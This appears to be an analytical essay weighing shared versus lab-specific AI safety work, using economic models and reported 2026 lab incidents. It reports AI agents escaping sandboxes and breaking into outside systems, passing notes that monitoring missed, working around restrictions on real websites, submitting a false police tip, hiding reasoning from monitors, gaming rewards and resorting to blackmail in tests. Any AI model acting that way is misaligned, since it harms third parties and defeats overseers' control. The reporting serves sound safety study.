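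Recruiting may well be worth that much to a lab that competes for a few hundred people. Karnofsky, the Anthropic adviser, told 80,000 Hours that recruiting is one way a responsible company can put pressure on the others, because they lose staff if they look careless. But a lab that shares safety work in order to recruit will favour work that impresses researchers. Maintaining a test suite and answering bug reports impresses hardly anyone, though it may help other developers more than a clever paper does.

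Influence over standards is another private benefit. If regulators or customers adopt a lab's test, the lab already has the software and the staff to run it, while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic gave up some of this influence when it passed Petri to a nonprofit.

Labs also share a reputation. A disaster at one could bring new regulation to all of them and drive away their customers, so each has some reason to help the others avoid it. But this benefit is a public good, so a lab can enjoy it while its rivals do the work. A large lab has more to lose, so it should be more willing to contribute.

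A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. Trout writes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear companies came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". The plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging facts about both began to come out. Because the whole industry had an interest in looking safe, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. The industry did later build an effective system for policing its own safety.

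### When the beneficiaries can pay

A lab would benefit most directly from such work by being paid for it. Tsoy models a case in which the company doing the safety work can charge the firms that benefit. The company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty.

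The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and chooses how much to produce. Training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's training helps every firm, but it suits each firm's business less well than training on the firm's own data.

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profits. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, which raises its own profits but not the industry's. The provider may do too little. Its training makes the model more valuable to every firm, but the provider captures only part of that value when it bargains with them. As a group, the firms would be willing to pay for more training, but each bargains alone.

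The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription fee and the firms still do some training themselves. If the provider has half the bargaining power, and the measure of how well its training transfers to the firms' tasks is also one half, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does roughly a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms also do less training when the provider does more, so the final products become safer only once the provider has done more than the firms would have done for themselves.

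Tsoy then tests several kinds of regulation, assuming that the regulator can enforce them perfectly:

| Measure | Effect on safety work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum safety level for the firms' products | None if the firms already meet it; otherwise an increase | Firms may stop using the model if the minimum is too strict |
| A minimum amount of safety work by the provider, with audits | The total stays the same or rises | The provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict |
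| Higher fines for accidents | An increase | Lower profits, and perhaps slower adoption of AI |
| Subsidies for safety work | An increase, if they go to whoever would do the extra work | Public money |

As long as the firms do some training of their own, a moderate minimum for the provider's safety work also raises the industry's profits, because it makes up for the bargaining problem. If liability moves from the firms to the provider without increasing in total, the provider charges the firms a higher fee, and everyone does as much safety work as before.

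Tsoy's model covers routine errors but not catastrophes. It has a single provider, though Tsoy also sketches a version with several, in which competition lowers the fees but doesn't change the amount of safety work. The model differs more from the labs' situation in that its firms pay the provider, whereas a rival lab can download a test suite for free. If a provider can do too little safety work even when it charges for it, a lab that gives its work to competitors should fall further short, unless it gains enough in reputation and recruits.

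### When cooperation is rational

Labs could in principle close the gap by agreeing that each will do its part. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, work out when a company should be willing to cooperate in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. This is mostly work on a lab's own models, but the reasoning applies to shared work too.

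Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that the other will cooperate. It gets A if both cooperate and B if it cooperates alone. It gets C if it leaves the other to cooperate alone, and D if neither does. Cooperating is rational when

p·A + (1 − p)·B > p·C + (1 − p)·D.

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so, which raises p. It is also more likely to cooperate if it would gain a lot from mutual cooperation, lose little by cooperating alone, or gain little by exploiting the other's cooperation, or if everyone would do badly when nobody cooperates.

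Trusting the other labs does not always make shared work the better choice. In the invented table, if the other four labs act together and choose shared work with probability p, a lab expects 20p + 4(1 − p) million dollars from shared work and 26p + 10(1 − p) million from work on its own models. The second is $6 million higher whatever p is, so even a lab that is certain of the others' good faith should work on its own models. That would change only if the payoffs did, for example if shared work attracted recruits worth more than $6 million to the lab.

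Now suppose the labs are considering a common testing standard, which is worth $20 million to each of them if all five adopt it and nothing otherwise. A lab that works on its own models instead saves $10 million whatever the others do. Joining is now rational if the lab thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all the others will join, so trust matters a lot. A published tool is more like the first case because a lab can use it without contributing. Standards and agreements to report incidents are probably more like the second, so labs should find it easier to cooperate on them.

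Askell and colleagues add that companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than if they dealt only once. If a rival contributes nothing, a lab can contribute less next time. But it can't take back what it has published, so to punish one rival without hurting the rest, it would have to share its next tool privately. It would also have to know what the rival was contributing, which is seldom public. Repetition would help less if progress were very fast, because a company that expects to be far ahead in a year has less reason to care how its rivals respond.

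Other industries where a head start is valuable, such as pharmaceuticals, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe products. For shared research, the corresponding remedies would be levies, insurance pools and public funding.

### Developers who do not want more caution

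All of this assumes that the labs want roughly the same thing and fail to get it, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer to slow down if the others did too. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this is "not at all what's going on in AI". He thinks too many developers don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. He expects that Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it withdrew from the race, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier. He also expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry.

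Karnofsky has a stake in this conclusion, because it makes Anthropic's place in the race easier to defend. The conclusion also conflicts with Gan's model, in which a lab that slows to the coordinated pace leads its rivals to slow part of the way. But Gan assumes that every lab counts a catastrophe as a loss, which Karnofsky doubts. Askell and colleagues make their argument conditional on the same point, describing responsible development as a collective action problem if companies would prefer risks closer to the best level for society. They believe that many would.

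If Karnofsky is right, the prisoner's dilemma can disappear. Suppose three of the five labs in the invented example see no value in shared safety work. A unit of shared work is then worth $8 million to the group, less than the $10 million from own-model work, so by their own values the labs are right to work on their own models. They have no reason to agree to do shared work, because three of them would be putting effort into something they don't want. In the first example, with v at $1 million for two labs and zero for the others, the two still do ten person-months, but the best total by the labs' own values falls from fifty to twenty.

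The rest of the argument still holds. The two concerned labs still ignore each other's gains, so they do half of what would be best for them. Exploratory research still costs a lot up front. People outside the labs bear the risk whether or not a developer believes in it, so the shortfall for society is as large as before. But the objection undermines the hope that labs will close that shortfall by agreement once they trust each other. Karnofsky himself sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level unless government policy plays an important part. That is consistent with his objection, because a law can bind developers who would never have signed an agreement.

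The labs' record so far is consistent with both free-riding and indifference. By the Future of Life Institute's count, three companies produced nearly all the safety publications and four produced none. A free-rider that values shared work slightly less than the leader does would produce none while the leader carries on, and an indifferent lab would also produce none. Whether the four use safety work that others give away would be better evidence. A free-rider will use it even if doing so slows development somewhat or costs some money, because it wanted the work but left others to fund it. An indifferent developer will use it only if it adds almost no delay or expense, or if it improves the product.

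## The case for a lab securing its own models first

Even if the field is short of shared safety work, a lab's next free researcher may do more good working on the lab's own models. Outsiders cannot access those models before release unless the lab allows it, and the lab is responsible for what the models do. Several of the most serious AI safety failures of 2026 also happened inside labs, during the labs' own tests.

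### What outsiders cannot reach

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways to find out whether a model behaves as its developer intends: fixed tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring during training and use. An outside researcher can use the first two on a released model, but she can't watch its training or read the records of employees using it. She also can't retrain it unless the developer publishes the weights.

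Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents depended on this kind of access. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August it realised the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work. The first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

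No outsider could have made that search without Anthropic's help. The company also reran the models from points partway through the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and examined their internal activity. It searched its training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on with the task. It found no single cause, but found that adding more alignment training reduced the habit.

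Labs can give outsiders some of this access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outsiders can also improve a lab's own checks. Anthropic discovered the missing transcripts while gathering files for METR. But when outsiders find a fault, the lab's staff still have to retrain the model.

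The drawback of private access is that everyone else has to rely on the lab's account. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," said Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). His concern is a valid reason to give more outsiders access, but not to take the lab's own staff off the work.

Without a government order, only the developer can stop a model from being released. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's testing of its own model found the problem before any customer had the model.

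Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault without removing the fault. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Barez's warning also applies to that model.

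### Dangers that begin before release

A lab's newest model exists inside the lab before anyone else can use it, and some models are never released. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and, in July, into those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A lab that tested models only before release would therefore not have tested it.

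OpenAI was not monitoring its own models effectively. Gioino reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident on July 5, a day after an internal service the agents were using became unstable and stopped.

By September the monitoring was better, though the isolation failed again. On the 20th, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been sealed. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two more barriers.

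In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described what the company now does at each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, has its strongest models attack the barriers, and monitors everything the models produce. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is strict at this stage partly because the models haven't finished their safety training. It also sometimes runs far more agents together than it would in public use, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. These agents take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

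When OpenAI employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk because isolation is no longer the main safeguard. Before allowing this use, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily its behaviour can be monitored, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions.

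Use by employees can expose faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes staff trying a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case they told it to post its results only on Slack, but it also published them on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such failures, but it found them because it had limited and monitored the model's use.

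OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, since steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. A shared test suite could hardly have included these tests in advance, because nobody knew about the faults until the model had been used.

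Some people at the labs now doubt that their strongest models can safely go any further. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers have not found a remedy. Her sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story, which would weaken any monitoring that depends on reading that reasoning. The article relies on unnamed sources and gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how common these problems are.

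One option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop customers from misusing them, but the research model behind the Hugging Face attack had no customers. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, also requires the company to have safeguards in place "irrespective of deployment plans" if a model in development reaches the "Critical" level of danger. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach that level in cybersecurity.

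### Responsibility for harm

A lab chooses to build its models, decides what they can access and makes money from them, so it seems to owe more to the people they might hurt than to people a rival's model might hurt. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist who also commented on the shelved model for the Science Media Centre, compared OpenAI to a carmaker. Nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. Helping other carmakers with their brakes would not make up for releasing that car.

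This responsibility covers tests as well as products. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken actions it should not have on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and reaching restricted data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

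Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic identified these actions only after they had happened. It thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by simply stating in the test instructions which systems Claude could use and what it could do there, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring.

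Governments have begun to turn this responsibility into law. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

However, a lab's responsibility for its own models does not determine where every researcher should work. If the ten free researchers could prevent twice as much harm by building a shared tool, someone who cares only about outcomes would have them build it. Someone who accepts the carmaker comparison would first want the lab's own models to reach an acceptable standard. But people on both sides tend to overlook that the lab can meet its duty by delaying a dangerous model while its researchers build the tool.

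### Work that fits only one model

Much of what a lab learns about one model is of little use for the next. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in simulations and tested several models in them. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems, but they show a large difference between models from the same company.

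The models also failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Clearer instructions might have stopped Opus 4.7 but helped less with Mythos 5.

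Labs also have to check their safeguards against each model. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

Safety arguments go out of date for the same reason. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its Summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage. That argument does not apply to a model trained a year later, and the company now publishes a new risk report every three to six months.

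Methods transfer better than findings do. For example, one of the simulations Anthropic used to test Claude drew on OpenAI's account of its own failure, the attack on Hugging Face. The differences between models are a good reason to keep people testing and repairing each new one, but a weaker reason not to share the tests, since another lab can use them to look for different faults.

### Whether customers already pay for it

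Customers already demand that labs fix the faults customers notice, as Trout pointed out about chatbots that make things up. For those faults, a critic might fairly reply that labs need no encouragement to secure their own models. Customers would probably also have noticed the faults Reuters described in GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI might well have lost business by releasing it. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is therefore weak evidence that the company will pay for safety when customers don't care.

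Customers are much less likely to notice what happens inside a lab. In the tests that led to the break-ins, both companies ran models without protections they had for public versions. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", Gioino reports. Anthropic later found in tests that the filters it built for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The labs had a reason to leave such protections off, because testers cannot see how dangerous a model is when filters block its behavior. But without those protections, something else has to contain the model, and no customer was asking for that.

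Anthropic has since built a safeguard for this gap. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The system then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

A lab also has selfish reasons to control its internal models. They may be able to read its source code, and their failures can embarrass it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety a month after the Hugging Face attack. But a lab is under no such pressure to fix an internal failure that nobody detects.

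Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and describing the problems in detail. But he complained that people have become numb to misalignment and respond only when it causes practical trouble for a planned deployment. Some frontier lab employees share his worry about incentives and told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

The objection is a good reason not to assign the next free researcher to faults that annoy customers. She will probably add more by working on containment, monitoring of internal use, and rare but severe failures. Regulation could create demand for this work too. OpenAI believes that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

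### Being overtaken by a careless rival

A lab can do all of this and still lose its lead to a competitor that does much less. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, but Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. Anthropic has also changed its policy on what it promises to do regardless of what its rivals do.

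But not all work on a lab's own models threatens its lead. Clearer test instructions take almost no time or money, while monitoring and isolation cost money and slow the lab somewhat. Suspending training or shelving a model would set it back much further. A lab that fears being overtaken has reason to hesitate over such long delays, but it has little reason to skip measures that barely slow it down. Keeping the lead also does little for safety if the leader can't control its own models, and a lab that neglected containment to stay ahead would become the careless rival that other labs worry about.

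The objection is harder to answer when rivals' models carry most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one lab's models have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and its rivals' models together have a 6 percent chance. If the ten researchers can halve the risk from their own lab's models, they remove one percentage point. A shared tool would have to cut the risk from the rivals' models by a sixth to do as much good. If the developers who would use the tool account for only half of the rivals' risk, it would have to cut the risk from their models by a third.

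That may be more than a single tool can do, particularly if the most careless developers are the least likely to use it. But if the risk were 1 percent from the lab's own models and 20 percent from its rivals', the tool would need to cut the rivals' risk by only a fortieth, and the case for working on the lab's own models would be much weaker.

### Flaws that other labs may share

Even a lab that puts its own models first should warn others when it finds a flaw that their models may share. Reinforcement learning is a likely source of such flaws because it is a main method of training AI models. Mills reports that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and that they may bypass safety restrictions if cheating earns a higher score. A lab that finds this in its own training has good reason to suspect it happens at other labs.

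OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some warnings. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal safety group makes the decision when staff disagree. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis.

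A lab can warn others about a flaw without publishing every detail. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. When a flaw is too dangerous to describe in public, a lab could tell its rivals privately. The lab will already have done the work of finding the flaw, and writing it up might take one of the ten researchers a week or two, leaving nearly all of the six months for the lab's own model.

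## The case for developing safety measures that rivals will copy

A lab that finds a flaw in its own model can do more than warn other developers. It can develop a fix that takes few resources to use and hope that they copy it. On this view, a lab works on its own models in order to produce safety measures that its rivals will adopt.

Holden Karnofsky made this case to 80,000 Hours in July 2025, about six months after he joined Anthropic. He described himself as "not exactly a neutral party" because of his job and his marriage to the company's president.

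### Three routes to influence

Karnofsky described three ways in which a competitive lab can reduce risk beyond its own models. It can make safety measures cheap and practical enough for other companies to use. It can benefit from a reputation for responsibility, especially in hiring, so that rivals have to become more responsible to compete. And it can publish what it learns about its own models, which may influence governments and the public whatever its competitors do.

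He is most drawn to making safety measures less burdensome. He likes to take an idea that sounds good, try it inside the company, discover "100 different ways in which it breaks", and fix them until the idea imposes little burden. Someone outside a lab could propose the same idea, but would have trouble finding out how it affects a product with millions of users.

Karnofsky's model is a campaign that asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded, funded the advocates. Ten protesters were sometimes enough to get a promise, and he estimates compliance at perhaps half or more. He thinks the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and made a real difference to the hens. In AI, he expects more of the effort to go into designing the equivalent of the cage-free standard.

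This reasoning affects which projects the ten researchers should choose. Suppose five labs pose equal risks. One project would cut the risk from the lab's own models by 40 percent but would be too burdensome for any rival to adopt. Another would cut it by only 20 percent but would be easy to adopt. If one rival adopts the easier measure, the two projects reduce total risk equally. If more rivals adopt it, the second project reduces total risk more.

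Publishing evidence doesn't require rivals to adopt anything. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to reach their goals or avoid being replaced. But outsiders could have run much of that study with ordinary customer access, so it made little use of what only a lab can see.

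### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to cheap product

Karnofsky gave Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, as one example of a measure that other companies could adopt. He said Anthropic had to put a good deal of effort into making them work at all, and then even more into making them cheap.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. It might allow questions about household chemicals and block instructions for making a nerve agent. Anthropic has a Claude model write large numbers of example requests and answers for each kind of content, then produces versions in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. It uses these examples to train two classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. One reads the user's request before Claude answers. The other reads the answer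 as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic adds to the list and generates new examples.

Anthropic tested the first prototype by challenging people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants succeeded, though together they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on a more practical version, and in January 2026 on one that needed much less computing power.

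| | Early 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters | About 1,700 hours of attacks turned up one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% |
| Added compute cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

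The resistance figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much stronger the filters became. In a public challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak for the early version.

The saving came mostly from running the filters in two stages. The newer version has a classifier that examines the request and the answer together, because some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or ask Claude to disguise its answer. Running that classifier on every conversation would take a lot of compute, so a check that needs far less runs first. It looks for suspicious patterns in Claude's internal activity, which Claude has to compute anyway, and passes only the conversations it flags to the classifier.

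Anthropic trained the lightweight check on Claude's internal activity, so another developer would have to follow the published method and train its own version. Some developers use similar filters, but that doesn't show they copied Anthropic. Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers, in December 2023, more than a year before Anthropic published its results. In July 2025 OpenAI described a two-stage monitor for its ChatGPT agent, in which a quick classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower model reasons about them. Anthropic published its two-stage design six months later, so if either company copied the other, Anthropic may have copied OpenAI.

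Even a filter that uses little computing power can lose a lab customers. Constantin's *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. Even a refusal rate of 0.05 percent can drive away a group of customers if most of the refusals fall on them. A rival that hopes to win those customers has a reason not to copy the filter.

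### How safety frameworks spread

The history is clearer for safety frameworks, the policies in which labs state which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Anthropic published the first from a leading lab, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
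| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework, and xAI publishes a draft |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, with agreed changes that bring it close to California's law |

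Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) goes through Anthropic's own assessment, which credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks and with the idea later appearing in both state laws. The order of events fits that account, but it also fits others. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that in 2023 he worked on the idea with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and the evaluator METR, and that they promoted it to AI companies. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. When OpenAI announced in October that it was working on one, it may have been following Anthropic or responding to the same advisers or government request.

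The frameworks have had some effect inside companies. Karnofsky said that after Anthropic adopted its policy, the security team protested that it needed more staff to comply, and got them. He also credits the policy with ensuring that Anthropic finished Constitutional Classifiers, which might otherwise have lost out to other priorities.

Publishing a framework is now weaker evidence of copying, because the law requires some companies to do it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the labs' example may have helped to produce the law, since legislators find it easier to require something that several large companies already do. Two months before California's governor signed SB 53, Karnofsky observed that most of the likely regulation borrowed heavily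 from the frameworks. Anthropic also took a direct part in SB 53. Constantin reports that Amodei lists this among nine decisions that he says hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

In its Summer 2026 index, the institute found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and Mistral both made the promise in Seoul. Writing a framework costs very little compared with training a model, so these companies' failure to publish full ones is a bad sign for the adoption of more expensive measures.

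A company can also copy a rival's safety framework without adopting the practices it describes. The institute's reviewers complain that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. At xAI they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

If labs copy one another's safety measures, they can also copy one another's decisions to weaken them. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some cite what competitors might do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to be open about the retreat it made in the 2026 version of its policy. But he expects that retreat to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to encourage those that already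 wanted to press on.

### Whether human feedback spread because it was safe or because it sold

Training from human feedback has spread further than any filter or framework. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, published an influential version in 2017. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. They wanted to give a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula, which is one of the basic problems of AI safety.

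In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Models trained this way also made up fewer facts and produced somewhat less toxic text. ChatGPT came out that November, and soon nearly every chatbot developer was using the method or a close variant. DeepSeek, which has no published safety framework, has described training a model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

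Human feedback reduced toxic text and made-up facts, which supports the view that it was a success for safety. But it seems to have spread so far for the reason sceptics give, which is that any company would want a small model that people prefer to one more than a hundred times its size. The method even reached companies that have shown little interest in other safety measures. Its safety benefits also look uneven. The Future of Life Institute gives DeepSeek a D− for current harms, and xAI and Mistral an F, although those grades also cover matters such as privacy and military use.

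Karnofsky's strategy can work even if rivals adopt a safety measure only to sell more of their models. But a measure's effect on sales still matters when the lab decides what its ten researchers should do. If a measure makes a product much better, rivals would probably have invented it before long, so the lab only makes it available sooner. If a measure drives customers away, rivals won't copy it. The researchers can make the most difference with measures that rivals would accept if given them but would not have paid to develop.

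### Responsibility as an advantage in hiring

The hiring route works only if researchers prefer careful employers and less careful employers change their practices in response. There is some evidence of this preference. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Karnofsky believes that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want the company to accept a safety tax, and that their talent gives the company enough of an advantage to bear it.

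There is less evidence that rivals change. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that xAI was apparently still hiring after its Grok model began to identify as Hitler. Karnofsky replied that xAI had a safety policy and took some safety measures, and that the world is safer if weaker companies do a little than if they do nothing. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

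The institute also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This is a problem for the hiring route because job applicants can read a chief executive's essay but can't inspect the company's monitoring. Competition for staff may therefore reward companies more for talking about safety than for spending money on it.

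A reputation for safety can also hurt a company. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, according to Fortune (2026), urged other lab researchers to follow his lead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. If worried researchers leave the industry altogether, careful labs lose the people who were supposed to give them an advantage.

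### Whether example works without trust

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, but only if it stays at the frontier. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team, quit in late summer 2026, partly because he had come to doubt that the company was making the world better.

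In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic justifies its speed by saying it has to stay ahead because nobody can trust its competitors to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives people at Anthropic a motive not to think better of OpenAI, since doing so would weaken the case for Anthropic's own work. Coxon made a similar complaint to Axios about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI".

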